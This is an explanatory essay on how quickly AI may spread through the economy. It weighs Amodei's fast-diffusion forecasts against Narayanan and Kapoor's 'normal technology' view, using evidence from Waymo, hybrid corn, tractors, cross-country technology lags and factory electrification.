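Drug approval is Cowen's main example. The FDA's review usually takes about a year, down from about two in the early 1990s, after Congress let the agency charge companies fees and hire more reviewers. Most of the roughly ten years it takes to develop a drug goes to research and trials. The FDA requires the trials, but companies and doctors would want many of them anyway, because about nine in ten drugs that enter human trials fail. If there were ten times as many good ideas for drugs, trials would therefore run short of patients and money before a backlog formed at the FDA. On the Lex Fridman Podcast, Amodei called the trial system a mixture of needless bureaucracy and real protection, and said it was hard to tell which was which. He thinks the system is, on balance, too cautious.

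### Resistance to AI in 2025 and 2026

New restrictions aimed at AI and automation have so far covered very little of the economy.

| Measure | What it restricts | How much of the economy it touches |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Texas's pause on grid approvals for data centres | New data centres that need grid power | Texas produces about 9% of US GDP, but its firms can still use AI that runs elsewhere |
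| California's ban on AI-only firing decisions | Dismissals without a human decision | About 18 million jobs, but only when an employer dismisses someone |
| Illinois's ban on AI therapy (2025) | Therapy by AI, but not office work for therapists | Well under 0.1% of US GDP |
| East and Gulf Coast dockworkers' contract (2025 to 2030) | Fully automated port terminals | About 0.03% of US workers, but roughly half of container imports |

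The California rule would take employers little time to follow. US employers lay off or dismiss about 1% of their workers each month. At that rate, California would have a little over two million cases a year. If a manager spent an hour on each, the total would be less than 0.01% of the hours that Californians work.

The Texas pause could matter more, because AI everywhere needs computing power. But developers can build in other states or generate their own electricity. The dockworkers' contract shows how a small group can matter if much of the economy depends on its work.

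None of these measures comes close to Cowen's estimate of 40% to 50% of GDP. His slow sectors are slow mainly because of rules, public funding and habits that existed long before AI. New laws could still spread if AI started to replace many professionals.

### Does competition wear the barriers down?

Amodei accepts that organisations resist change, but he expects the barriers to "fall apart gradually and then all at once". He bases this on what he has seen while selling AI to companies and governments. In his account, a few people inside a large organisation understand what AI can do but can't change it alone. Their case gets stronger when a rival starts using AI. Enthusiasts at a bank can warn that a hedge fund will take its customers, and government officials can point to China. He also suggests in his essay that AI could help improve the clinical trial system, or help set up new jurisdictions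 where trials involve less bureaucracy.

His experience is probably not typical, because organisations that talk to an AI company are already interested in AI, and even they can be slow. A guest on the podcast Cheeky Pint says that chief executives of banks and insurers often understand AI's potential, but that a company with 10,000 or 100,000 employees is set up to work in a certain way. Coding has changed faster because programmers are socially and technically close to the people who build the models. Faster, Please!'s *AI anxiety* adds that large, regulated institutions have to spend heavily on data systems, new procedures, compliance and training before AI pays off.

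Competition does not always force firms to adopt a better technology quickly, either. The soccer-ball makers in Sialkot sold almost everything they made on competitive export markets, yet for at least 15 months most of them ignored a free tool that would have raised their profits. The tool's 1% cost saving was perhaps too small for the firms that adopted it to drive others out of business. If AI cut costs by a third, firms could not ignore it for as long.

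New firms sometimes avoid the incumbents. A New York taxi medallion, the permit needed to run a yellow cab, cost more than $1 million in 2014. Uber and similar companies sold rides without medallions, and by 2018 the price had fallen below $200,000. Uber grew so fast that its customers became a political force before regulators could act. The incumbents did better in Denmark, where Uber left in 2017 after a new law required fare meters and seat sensors. It returned only in 2025, working with a licensed taxi firm.

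Newcomers have found it harder to displace hospitals and universities. Amazon, Berkshire Hathaway and JPMorgan Chase founded a company called Haven in 2018 to make health care cheaper for their employees, and closed it three years later. Free online courses from leading universities attracted millions of students after 2012, and some of the courses' founders expected most universities to disappear. But students mostly wanted degrees, which existing universities still controlled.

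Countries can also ignore their rivals for a long time. American farmers began planting genetically modified crops on a large scale in 1996. Almost thirty years later, farmers in the European Union were growing only one such crop commercially, a type of maize, nearly all of it in Spain and Portugal. European farmers had subsidies, and most European consumers didn't want the crops, so there was little pressure to adopt them. American states have moved more on medical AI. In January 2026 Utah began a trial that lets an AI system from Doctronic renew some prescriptions without a doctor, and other states can copy it if it goes well.

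Amodei's mechanism works only where a rival can take away customers or money. Banks, software companies and manufacturers have such rivals, and five to ten years seems a reasonable guess for many of them. A tax office has none, and a public university or a local hospital often has few. Sana Labs quotes Cowen as saying that in many of these cases start-ups will have to displace the existing institutions, which "can take a generation".

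## What do the forecasts between the extremes say?

In the two best-known forecasts between singularity and stagnation, Amodei expects a transformation within five to ten years of powerful AI arriving, while Narayanan and Kapoor expect it to take decades. Both sides accept that AI will become far more capable and that organisations need time to put it to use. They disagree about how long that will take and whether better AI would speed it up.

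### Amodei's compressed century

Amodei's most detailed forecast is about biology. He expects powerful AI to deliver the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine within five to ten years, and calls this the "compressed 21st century". By his estimate, biologists make about one major discovery a year, often a tool for measuring or changing living cells, and these discoveries drive more than half of the field's progress. A small number of researchers make them, often repeatedly. Amodei concludes that the discoveries depend more on skill than on lengthy experiments, so millions of very skilled AI systems could make many more of them.

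Amodei guesses that doctors could prevent or treat nearly all infectious diseases, and that cancer deaths could fall by 95% or more. The cancer figure amounts to more than a century of progress at the recent rate. He says cancer death rates have been falling by about 2% a year. At that rate they would fall by 64% in 50 years and 87% in 100, and would take almost 150 years to fall by 95%.

Medicine suits Amodei's argument unusually well, because doctors and patients generally use a new drug once it exists. He is less confident about economic growth, where human rules and habits matter more. For developing countries he describes a "dream scenario" of 20% growth a year, half from better economic decisions and half from new technology. At that rate, sub-Saharan Africa would need about ten years to get from $2,000 per person to China's current level of about $13,000, even if its population stopped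 growing. Amodei says the dream scenario will not happen by default.

### One exponential after another

In a February 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, Amodei described one exponential curve for the capability of AI models and a second, following it, for their spread through the economy. He expects them to spread much faster than any earlier technology, but still at a limited speed. He pointed to Anthropic's revenue, which had grown about tenfold a year for three years, though he accepted that this rate could not last forever.

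He put the chance of powerful AI at 90% within ten years and, on a hunch, at roughly 50/50 within one to three years. He was less sure when trillions of dollars in revenue would follow. He thought it might take another one or two years, or conceivably five.

Anthropic must order data centres a year or two ahead, so it has to bet money on that gap. Amodei said that the company would go bankrupt if it bought enough computing power for a trillion dollars of revenue and earned only $800 billion. Anthropic therefore buys less than it would if he were certain that adoption would keep up. He has a commercial interest in forecasting fast change, so this caution is good evidence that he takes slow diffusion seriously.

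### Is diffusion an excuse?

Patel replied that diffusion is "cope", a comforting excuse people make when a model can't do something. He argued that AI should be easier to bring into a firm than a new employee, because it can read the firm's files and messages in minutes and share what it learns with its other copies. A firm that has tested one copy can also add more without risking a bad hire. Employers worldwide still pay people more than $50 trillion a year, and Patel thinks firms would already be using AI if it could do that work.

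He gave an example from his own business, where he had tried for years to build AI tools for text-only tasks such as choosing the best clips from a transcript. The models did a "seven-out-of-ten job", but he couldn't coach them to improve as he would an employee, so he still hires people.

Amodei answered with the example of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. A developer can set it up very easily, but large companies adopt it many months later than start-ups do. Their legal, security and compliance teams have to approve it, and executives have to justify spending perhaps $50 million and then work out how 3,000 developers will start using it. Both kinds of firm can buy the same tool, so its abilities can't explain the whole delay, although a large company's old software may be harder for it to work on.

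Amodei also conceded part of Patel's point. He said that AI was not yet reliable enough at using ordinary computer programs, and that this was holding back deployment. He did not claim that powerful AI already existed and only lacked customers. If it existed, he said, "we would know it".

The two explanations predict different patterns of use. If company procedures are the obstacle, people who face none should already be getting very large gains, and large firms should keep finding more work for the same model for years after its release. If missing ability is the obstacle, even small, enthusiastic users should still be paying people to do the same tasks, and use should jump in firms of every kind when a better model comes out.

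Patel's podcast has no large bureaucracy, so his experience suggests that the models lack ability. AI companies are another test, because they don't have to buy their own models. Amodei estimated that coding models gave an overall speed-up of 15–20%, compared with perhaps 5% six months earlier. In October 2026 Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said that several Google teams had shipped 35% more code with a new model, according to Free Press Journal's *Google's AI Push Is Lifting Search*. Anthropic's engineers reported much larger gains in a staff survey, but they probably overestimated them.

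These are company claims, and more code does not necessarily mean better products. But even if the claims are accurate, a workforce of geniuses should achieve much more than an extra 35%. Gaps in AI's abilities or slow steps elsewhere in the work must explain most of the shortfall at the AI companies. Slow diffusion better explains why a food wholesaler lags behind Anthropic.

Patel's comparison with hiring also leaves out the employment contracts, insurance and professional licences that exist to make hiring people easier. A manager knows who is responsible when a new accountant makes a mistake, but may not know who is responsible when an AI system does. An AI system could therefore be harder to take on than an accountant, even if it is just as capable.

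### Why Narayanan and Kapoor expect decades

*AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) compares AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world profoundly but gradually. Narayanan and Kapoor call new AI methods "invention" and the products built with them "innovation". Adoption and diffusion follow. Narayanan's slides of the same name split diffusion into early adoption and adaptation.

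| Stage | Example | What limits its speed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Invention | Large language models | Researchers crowd around popular ideas, and computing power is expensive |
| Innovation | An AI code editor | Developers have to learn from real use, where mistakes can be costly |
| Early adoption | People making simple apps with AI | Users need time to change their habits and learn what the tool gets wrong |
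| Adaptation | Software tailored to each person | Organisations and laws change slowly, and often only when many people act together |

The limits are strictest where mistakes do serious harm. Narayanan and Kapoor examined about 50 uses of software to make decisions about people by predicting their behaviour, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime. Most of the programs relied on decades-old statistical methods, partly because it is hard to foresee how more complex models will fail.

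Good test results can mislead, as they did for a hospital tool that the software company Epic built to detect sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool did well in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in testing it was partly detecting sepsis that doctors had already found.

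Safer work has its own delays. Much of what employees know isn't written down, so AI developers may have to learn it separately in each industry, or even in each company. Privacy rules can stop them from pooling the data. After a product comes out, customers change how they work, which reveals new problems for developers to solve. Narayanan and Kapoor say this cycle took several decades for electricity, computers and the internet, and they expect the same for AI. They argue that even if new methods arrived arbitrarily fast, the later stages would still limit how fast AI changed the economy.

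### Learning to drive

Their main example of learning that needs deployment is the self-driving car. AlphaZero, a game-playing system from Google DeepMind, became better at chess than any person after only hours of playing against itself. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop. Better software let them drive in more realistic conditions, which gave developers better data for improving the software. But this took more than two decades, because developers couldn't safely expand each round of testing much beyond the last. Narayanan and Kapoor think caution also helped commercially. Cruise, which deployed its cars more aggressively than its rival Waymo, fell behind after it lost its licence.

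Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, was operating in 15 American cities by the end of October 2026, according to Infobae's *Alphabet apuesta por los robotaxis de Waymo* (2026). Liberal.gr's *Waymo* reports that its paid rides rose from 50,000 a week in May 2024 to 500,000 in March 2026. By the same account, Uber provides more than a million trips an hour, so it matches Waymo's weekly total in about half an hour. The Alphabet division that includes Waymo lost $2.05 billion in the third quarter on revenue of $372 million, according to Hong's *Waymo's backers valued it at $126 billion* (2026).

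California publishes the most detailed figures, which Hubbard (2026) analyses in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*. Waymo completed 1.53 million driverless rides there in September, 50% more than a year earlier. Over the quarter, its cars had no rider for 47.9% of their miles, and remote staff helped about four times per hundred rides. Including minor contact, Waymo reported 6.0 collisions per million miles, its lowest rate in seven quarters.

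Waymo would match Uber's passenger trips in a little over four and a half years at its overall growth rate from May 2024 to March 2026, or in about fourteen years at California's rate of 50% a year. Much of the difference comes from new cities, since Waymo opened seven of its ten in the year before March 2026. It can also expand quickly where it already operates. In late October it announced almost 250 square miles of extra coverage in five markets within a week (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*).

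The history of self-driving cars therefore supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view that making AI safe enough for dangerous work can take a long time. Amodei's view better fits what happens after that, because much of what the cars learned in the first cities evidently works in others.

### Where the two sides agree

In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (September 2025) corrected some misreadings of their earlier essay, including the idea that "normal" meant dull or predictable. Interest in the essay had risen after OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed many people. They said that neither one weak release nor a breakthrough was a reason to accept or reject their view, because their forecast is about what happens after a capability exists.

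Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish deployment from diffusion. OpenAI can give hundreds of millions of people a new feature overnight, but those people still have to use it. Almost a year after ChatGPT first offered "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of users chose them on any given day. GPT-5 then began selecting such models automatically, and their use rose dramatically. This example partly weakens the argument, because one product change quickly raised use that had stayed low for months. Institutions are harder to change. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that air traffic control still uses mid-twentieth-century technology, although the drawbacks of not modernising it are obvious.

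In November 2025, Asterisk published *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, a joint statement by the *AI as Normal Technology* authors and three *AI 2027* authors. It defines "strong AGI" as AI that can do virtually everything people can, at least as well as the best of them, but faster and more cheaply. Both sides agree that AI will be a normal technology until strong AGI exists. They also think AI could beat experts on most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028 and still sometimes fail to book a flight to Paris in 2029.

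The forecasts differ widely on what comes later. The three *AI 2027* authors gave median dates of 2030, 2033 and 2035 for strong AGI. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least 50 years. But they accept that if developers built and deployed strong AGI within a decade, "things would not be normal at all".

That concession weakens their claim that the speed of AI progress hardly matters. Their forecast of decades depends on strong AGI not arriving soon. They think it won't, because AI would have to learn many of the necessary skills from the real world rather than in a laboratory, as self-driving cars did. So their dispute with *AI 2027* is largely about how much real-world practice AI needs. A commenter on Asterisk's page doubts that practice is scarce, since so many people already use AI, and asks whether it would need 10,000 examples of complicated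 travel bookings rather than ten.

### Does AI that acts alone break the analogy?

An electric motor could not redesign a factory to make better use of electricity. People had to work that out, which took decades. The blogger oliviahelens rejects Narayanan and Kapoor's description of AI as a tool that people control in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, because AI might become a highly autonomous entity.

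If it did, it could do some of the adapting itself. In the heat pump firm, such a system could write the software that connects it to the old customer records, test that software and train the staff. That would speed up innovation and early adoption, but it would not change a rule that an engineer must sign every plan. The comparison with electricity is therefore stronger where a legislature or regulator has to act first than for private firms with few legal restrictions.

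Firms will also let AI act alone only if they can rely on it. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that firms will keep people in control for commercial reasons, because poorly controlled AI makes too many mistakes. In newer work with other researchers, they propose measuring an AI agent's reliability separately from its accuracy, since reliability has lagged behind, according to the Berkman Klein Center (2026). For example, an agent that gets 99 of every 100 flight bookings right is very accurate, but a travel agency that handles 1,000 bookings a day would still have ten wrong ones every day, and its staff might have to check all 1,000 to find them.

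Both middle views are hard to refute. Narayanan and Kapoor decline to describe the world of 2035 or 2045, and they don't treat new AI capabilities alone as evidence against their view. But they say they are more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement. Fast growth in a heavily regulated industry whose rules had not changed would also be strong evidence against their view.

Amodei's forecast of five to ten years starts only when powerful AI arrives, and "we would know it" is not a precise test of when that is. His most detailed forecast is also about biology, a field where he expects intelligence to help a great deal. People who expect a singularity can instead object that he mostly considers what one level of powerful AI would do, although AI would presumably keep improving during those ten years.

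Amodei's forecast falls between *AI 2027* and the view of Narayanan and Kapoor. He expects very rapid progress in AI but accepts that institutions slow its use. Narayanan and Kapoor warn that attempts to find such a middle ground may be inconsistent, but Amodei's two claims don't contradict each other, because he expects competition and better AI to overcome most of the barriers in years instead of decades.

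### What each view predicts for four sectors

The entries for construction are inferences from each side's general argument.

| Sector | Amodei | Narayanan and Kapoor |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Software | AI can do whole programming projects within one or two years of early 2026 | Coding tools help, but people still specify and check the work |
| Medicine | 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10 years | Routine uses such as transcribing notes spread first, and high-stakes uses spread slowly |
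| Construction | Better designs and materials within years, but building still takes time | Decades, as each firm learns how to use AI on its sites |
| Government | AI helps people claim benefits, pay taxes and follow building rules, if governments adopt it | The timing is very uncertain because it depends on reforming institutions |

The two views of software are closer than they appear in the table. Amodei told Patel that AI writing 90% of a company's code is "a very weak criterion", far from AI doing 90% of its engineers' tasks and even further from the company needing 90% fewer engineers. He expects all of these to happen eventually, but says that engineers could at first shift to managing the AI's work, much as Narayanan and Kapoor predict.

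Amodei disagrees most with Narayanan and Kapoor about medicine. He thinks a very effective drug could get through trials and approval in about a year, with many drugs in trials at once. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that societies will allow a rapid increase in experiments on people, and think societies probably shouldn't allow it. If Amodei is right, the number of important new treatments reaching patients each year should rise about tenfold within a few years of powerful AI arriving.

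## How long did earlier technologies take to spread?

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to take decades to spread, partly because electricity, computers and the internet did. Economists' estimates of how long these and many other technologies took range from about two years to more than a century. The estimates vary both because the technologies spread at different speeds and because researchers counted different things and started counting at different points.

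### The S-curve

The standard formula for an S-curve is the logistic:

Y = K ÷ (1 + e^−(a + b × t))

Y is the share of possible users who have adopted the technology by year t, and K is the ceiling that this share approaches. The rate b sets how quickly Y approaches K, and a shifts the curve earlier or later. Adoption is fastest when Y reaches half of K.

Economists often measure the speed of adoption by how long it takes to rise from 10% to 90% of its ceiling. Over that span, e^−(a + b × t) falls from 9 to 1/9, so a + b × t rises by ln 81, or about 4.39. This takes 4.39 ÷ b years, which is about 29 years if b is 0.15 and about 9 years if b is 0.5.

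*How Do New Technologies Diffuse?* (Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, 2026) describes two kinds of explanation for the S-shaped curve of adoption. In one, people learn about a technology from its users, so adoption speeds up as users multiply and slows when few non-users are left. In the other, everyone may know about the technology, but some people gain more from it than others, so even well-informed people adopt it at different times. A few buy it while it is expensive and crude, most buy it as it gets better and cheaper, and the rest follow.

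Early adoption figures are a poor guide to how many firms will eventually adopt a technology. On a logistic curve with a growth rate (b) of 0.5 per year, adoption takes about 1.4 years to rise from 1% to 2% of firms if every firm will eventually adopt, and about 1.6 years if only a tenth will, a difference few surveys could detect.

The typical S-curve of adoption takes decades. *Frictionless Technology Diffusion* (Manuelli and Seshadri, 2014) cites two studies. In one, 21 innovations took 15 years to go from 10% to 90% adoption. In the other, most of the 265 innovations took between 15 and 30 years. Diesel locomotives took 25 years and steam locomotives took 54.

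### Hybrid corn

American farmers switched to hybrid corn much faster. Hybrid corn is bred by crossing different lines, and it yields more than ordinary corn. In *Hybrid Corn*, Griliches (1957) fitted logistic curves to adoption in each state and in smaller districts to compare when it began, how fast it went and where it would level off. By his estimates, adoption took between 4 and 12 years to rise from 10% to 90%. Iowa was among the fastest states. Its farmers had almost finished switching by the early 1940s, when Alabama's had hardly begun.

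Griliches found that profit explained much of the difference in how quickly regions adopted hybrid corn. A hybrid that raises yields by 15% gives a farmer 9 extra bushels an acre on land that yields 60, but only 3 on land that yields 20. Farmers in both places have to buy new seed every year, because the offspring of hybrid corn do worse than their parents. Switching was therefore worth much more in Iowa, where the soil is rich.

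Profit also helps explain why some regions started late. A hybrid bred for Iowa did badly in Alabama, so breeders had to develop new varieties for each region. Seed companies went first to the regions where they could sell the most seed.

Sutch, in *Adoption of Hybrid Corn*, disputes part of this account, arguing that hybrids had no clear economic advantage as late as 1936 and that a publicity campaign by the US Department of Agriculture persuaded many of the earliest adopters. The secretary of agriculture, Henry Wallace, had founded the leading hybrid seed company. More farmers then switched because hybrids better survived the droughts of 1934 and 1936. This is a serious objection for the first few years, but later hybrids were clearly better, so profit can still explain most of the spread.

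Griliches was not entirely happy with the logistic curve, in which adoption rises simply because time passes. In an appendix to his thesis, he had tried a model in which the rate of adoption depended directly on profitability.

The four years in Iowa also leave out the roughly three decades between the first serious research on hybrid corn and its large-scale commercial use. In *Hybrid Corn and the Economics of Innovation* (1960), Griliches dated the start of that research to the first years of the twentieth century and the commercial use to the early 1930s.

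### From invention to first use

In *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, Comin and Hobijn (2010) measured how long 166 countries took to adopt 15 technologies, including steamships, railways, telephones, electricity, cars and the internet. They found that countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention on average.

Records of first use are patchy, so Comin and Hobijn estimated when each technology arrived in a country from how much the country used it between 1820 and 2003. After a technology arrives, its use grows very fast in percentage terms and then more slowly. If growth is slowing more sharply in one country than in another, the country with the sharper slowdown probably started using the technology more recently. The method ignores the level of use, so a country doesn't look like a late adopter just because it has few ships.

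The first American patent for a steamboat dates from 1788. An earlier version of the paper, Comin and Hobijn (2008), estimates that the United States adopted steam and motor ships in 1813, Argentina in 1868, Japan in 1901 and Nigeria in 1959.

Individual estimates like these are rough. The 2008 version started with 1,278 combinations of country and technology, and Comin and Hobijn discarded about a third of them, mostly because the method had dated adoption to more than ten years before the invention. The method also assumes that the curve has the same basic shape everywhere as in the United States. The average wait in that version was 47 years, but the median was 35, because a minority of very long waits raised the average.

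Newer technologies reached countries sooner after they were invented. On average, countries waited 4.3 years less for a technology invented ten years after another. The trend was almost the same before and after 1950, so it began long before computers. Comin and Hobijn point out that the trend can't continue forever.

Economists use this evidence when they forecast the effects of AI. Karger and colleagues cite Comin and Hobijn for the claim that even the most powerful technologies can take decades to change the whole economy, and the economists they surveyed gave adoption lags as one reason to expect growth near its past rate. But the survey was about the United States, which adopted most technologies much sooner than other countries. The 45-year average includes many poor countries, so it is of little use for forecasting American growth. It also leaves out the years a technology takes to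 spread within a country after its first use there.

### Early arrival and light use

Once a technology arrives, some countries use it far more than others. In *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?*, Comin and Mestieri (2017) measured how late 25 technologies arrived in 139 countries and how intensively each country used them. On a chart of telephone lines over time, a late start shifts a country's curve to the right, and light use shifts it down.

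Over two centuries, the gap between rich and poor countries narrowed in how long they took to adopt new technologies, but widened in how intensively they used them. On average, non-Western countries used a technology about 47% as intensively as Western ones.

The difference in use had a large effect on incomes. Average income in Western countries was 1.9 times the average elsewhere in 1820 and 7.2 times in 2000. When Comin and Mestieri put their estimates into a growth model, it reproduced about three quarters of that increase. Late arrival accounts for much of the divergence in the nineteenth century, and light use accounts for the divergence in the twentieth. Comin and Mestieri don't try to explain why the gap in use widened.

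Comin, Hobijn and Rovito found in *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion* that the logistic S-curve also fits badly once the figures include how much each adopter uses a technology. The share of homes connected to the grid can't exceed 100%, for example, but those homes can go on using more electricity for decades.

### Why American farmers kept their horses

American farms had more than 26 million horses and mules in 1920 and still had about 3 million in 1960. Many economists thought farmers had been too slow to buy tractors. One study of the Corn Belt concluded that in 1929, for every farmer who owned a tractor, there was another who should have bought one. Tractors cost about as much in the 1920s as in the 1940s and 1950s, but farmers adopted them much faster in the later decades.

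Manuelli and Seshadri show that farmers had good reasons to wait to buy tractors. The tractors of 1920 were poor, and by the paper's index the average new tractor more than doubled in quality between 1920 and 1955. Tractors also needed less labour than horses, but farm labour was cheap. Real farm wages were flat until about 1930, halved by 1934 and doubled only in the 1940s.

Suppose a tractor costs a farmer $150 a year more than his horses and saves 500 hours of work a year. If he pays his workers 20 cents an hour, the tractor saves $100 in wages, so he loses $50 a year by buying it. If wages double, he gains $50 a year. A better tractor that saves 1,000 hours at the same cost would pay for itself even at the old wage.

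To test this explanation, Manuelli and Seshadri built a model in which farmers could rent any machine or animal and change their methods freely. Given actual prices, wages and tractor quality, the model closely matches the number of tractors on American farms from 1910 to 1960, including the S shape. Holding wages at their 1910 level makes the model predict about 30% fewer tractors than farmers had in the late 1950s, and holding tractor quality at its 1910 level instead makes the shortfall much larger.

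The test is weaker than the close fit suggests, because some of the model's numbers were chosen to match the tractors and horses on farms in 1910 and 1960, so only the path between those years tests it. The model also takes the gradual improvement of tractors as given, and barriers may have slowed that improvement. It shows that institutional barriers aren't needed to explain the farmers' behaviour, but it can't rule them out.

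Early tractors also did only some of the work on a farm. They could pull a plough through an empty field, but most would have crushed growing corn. Gross found in *Scale versus Scope in the Diffusion of New Technology* that tractors spread rapidly in the jobs they could do, and reached other jobs only after manufacturers developed more general machines.

Diesel locomotives also spread slowly. An American company built the first one in 1924, but railways adopted them widely only in the 1940s and 1950s, after the engines had improved and wages had risen.

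If AI resembles the tractor, firms that use little of it may be right to wait, because it isn't yet good or cheap enough for their work. Patel explains slow adoption in a similar way. The tractor's history also suggests that if AI pushed down the wages of the workers it competes with, employers would have less reason to replace them.

### Mobile phones and the internet

Mobile phones and the internet reached most countries much sooner than older technologies did. Fink and colleagues, who extended Comin and Mestieri's method to 31 technologies, estimate an average lag of 14 years for mobile phones and 6 for the internet, compared with 51 for the fixed telephone. Comin (2016) notes that both technologies reached poor countries within very few years of rich ones.

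A mobile phone company can serve thousands of people from one mast without running a wire to every home, so countries with few fixed lines didn't have to build more. Most buyers were individuals who didn't have to reorganise a business or ask a regulator. Prepaid cards let people buy small amounts of service without a contract. The internet at first used telephone lines and computers that many people already had. Each new user made both networks more useful to everyone else.

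Even so, the internet took a long time to reach the last users. In surveys by the Pew Research Center, 14% of American adults used it in 1995, 52% in 2000 and 90% in 2019. A logistic curve through the first two figures, with a ceiling of 100%, reaches 90% by 2006. Actual adoption took thirteen years longer because older, poorer and rural people joined more slowly than the curve predicts.

Developing countries also got mobile phones and the internet early, but they use both technologies less than half as intensively as advanced countries do, according to estimates by Fink and colleagues.

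### How the starting date and the measure change the result

The table shows the starting dates that Fink and colleagues chose and the average lag for the countries with usable estimates.

| Technology | Starting date | What they counted | Countries | Average lag (years) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Steam and motor ships | 1788 | Tonnage | 38 | 119 |
| Telephone | 1876 | Telephone lines | 49 | 51 |
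| Electricity | 1882 | Electricity produced | 73 | 49 |
| Cars | 1885 | Cars in use | 60 | 39 |
| Tractors | 1892 | Tractors in use | 86 | 65 |
| Solar power | 1954 | Electricity generated | 35 | 56 |
| Mobile phones | 1973 | Phones in use | 71 | 14 |
| Personal computers | 1973 | Computers in use | 63 | 14 |
| Electric cars | 1973 | Cars in use | 21 | 37 |
| Internet | 1983 | Users | 43 | 6 |
| 4G mobile networks | 2009 | People within range of a network | 32 | 2 |

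Solar power and electric cars show that a newer technology doesn't always arrive sooner, but the lag for electric cars depends a lot on the starting date. Fink and colleagues count from a General Motors prototype of 1973 to the average country's adoption in 2010, a lag of 37 years. Companies were already selling electric cars in 1900, and counting from then would give a lag of 110 years. Counting from the first mass-produced modern models, which went on sale around 2010, would give almost no lag. For the internet, counting from the first link of its predecessor in 1969 would raise the lag from 6 years to 20.

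The measured lag for AI also depends on the start date. It would be 66 years longer if a historian counted from 1956, when researchers held the workshop that gave the field its name, than from November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT.

The choice of measure matters as much. The two-year lag for 4G is based on how many people live within range of a network, whether or not they own a phone. Fink and colleagues report that the gap in intensity between rich and poor countries is closing for technologies invented after 1990, but their only data on such technologies are coverage figures for 2G, 3G and 4G. Those figures are good evidence that companies built networks quickly in poor countries, but only weak evidence of how much people used them.

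Narayanan gives a similar example for AI in his slides. Among American adults, 40% use generative AI, but use it for only 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours. A forecaster could place AI near the middle of its S-curve based on the first figure, or at the very beginning based on the second.

### What the historical record leaves out

These averages leave out failed technologies because Fink and colleagues, following Comin and Mestieri, chose technologies that rich and poor countries had both widely adopted. Their list excludes Concorde and the thousands of inventions that hardly anyone bought. The averages can't show how likely a new technology is to spread, so they make diffusion look more certain than it was. Fink and colleagues also had to drop 958 of their 2,233 estimates as implausible or imprecise, which could bias the results in either direction.

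AI may spread faster than the list suggests, because many of the technologies on it, such as ships, railways and power stations, take years to build in every country that wants them. A firm can start using AI on the computers it already owns, so personal computers and the internet are closer comparisons. The data centres that run AI do take years to build, but one can serve customers in many countries.

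The biggest difference between AI and earlier technologies is that AI might do some of the work of its own adoption. The historical record has no example of this, so we can't tell from it how much time that would save. oliviahelens accepts that AI's effects may be gradual at first, but rightly says this doesn't make AI continuous with past technologies.

If AI could adapt itself to each firm, it would remove the kind of delay that kept hybrid corn out of the South for years. But firms would still compare AI's full cost with the wages it saved, so the kind of delay that slowed the tractor could remain.

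Past technologies spread at speeds too different to give a useful forecast on their own. Suppose that in 2026 a tenth of the firms in some industry use AI for most of the work it can do. If AI then spread as fast as hybrid corn did among Iowa's farmers, 90% of the firms would use it this way by 2030. If it took the more usual 15 to 30 years, they would reach 90% between 2041 and 2056, and if it spread as slowly as steam locomotives did, they would reach it in 2080.

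The studies of corn and tractors suggest that the choice between these dates depends on how much adopters gain. An AI system that cut a firm's costs by a third and needed little checking would probably spread about as fast as hybrid corn did in Iowa. If employees had to check every answer, it would probably spread more slowly, like the tractor in 1920. None of the technologies in these studies took less than about four years to go from 10% to 90% adoption, so adoption within months would be faster than any of them. Hybrid corn is a precedent for Amodei's five to ten years, but Iowa farmers only had to buy different seed, which they could plant in the same fields with the same equipment.

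## Why did productivity gains arrive so long after the invention?

By 1919 electric motors drove more than half of the machinery in American factories, yet output per hour was growing no faster than it had in the 1890s. Growth sped up only in the 1920s, about forty years after the first commercial power stations opened. Many economists think factories needed those decades to reorganise, and some expect a similar delay with AI.

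### From one steam engine to a motor on every machine

In a steam-powered factory, one engine turned metal shafts that hung from the ceiling along the length of each floor, and leather belts connected the shafts to the machines. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) describes the drawbacks of this system. The machines had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts. All the shafts turned all day, even when only a few machines were in use, and a breakdown could stop the entire factory.

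American manufacturers probably first used electric power in 1883. At first they replaced the steam engine with a large motor and kept the shafts and belts. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, one motor drove 1,200 looms this way. Small firms often saved money by switching, but a big steam engine was usually cheaper for a factory that needed a lot of power.

In the 1890s some factories began to use group drive, in which each of several motors turned a short shaft for one group of machines. General Electric's plant in Schenectady, New York, used 43 motors this way. Managers could put departments in separate wings and switch off the motors in any department that had no work. Group drive typically cut coal use by 20 to 25%. But fuel was at most about 3% of production costs, so this saving lowered total costs by less than 1%.

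The last step was unit drive, with a motor on every machine. It needed five to seven times as much motor capacity as group drive, because each motor had to handle its machine's heaviest load. But managers could now arrange the machines in the order of the work. With no shafts overhead, they could also install cranes and better lighting, and put up lighter buildings. In 1901 the engineer F. B. Crocker summarised reports from factories whose output had often risen by 20 or 30% with the same machines, floor space and workers. Those were the factories' own estimates, but even a much smaller gain would have been worth more than the coal.

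Engineers were already debating unit drive in 1895, and by 1904 most of them expected it to become standard for large tools. It became the most common system only around the 1920s. David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, attribute the delay largely to the old factories, which still worked and were not worth scrapping. Devine adds that toolmakers had designed their machines for belts and were slow to redesign them. Cheap electricity from power companies was also scarce until about the First World War. In 1909 factories still generated their own power for 64% of their motor capacity.

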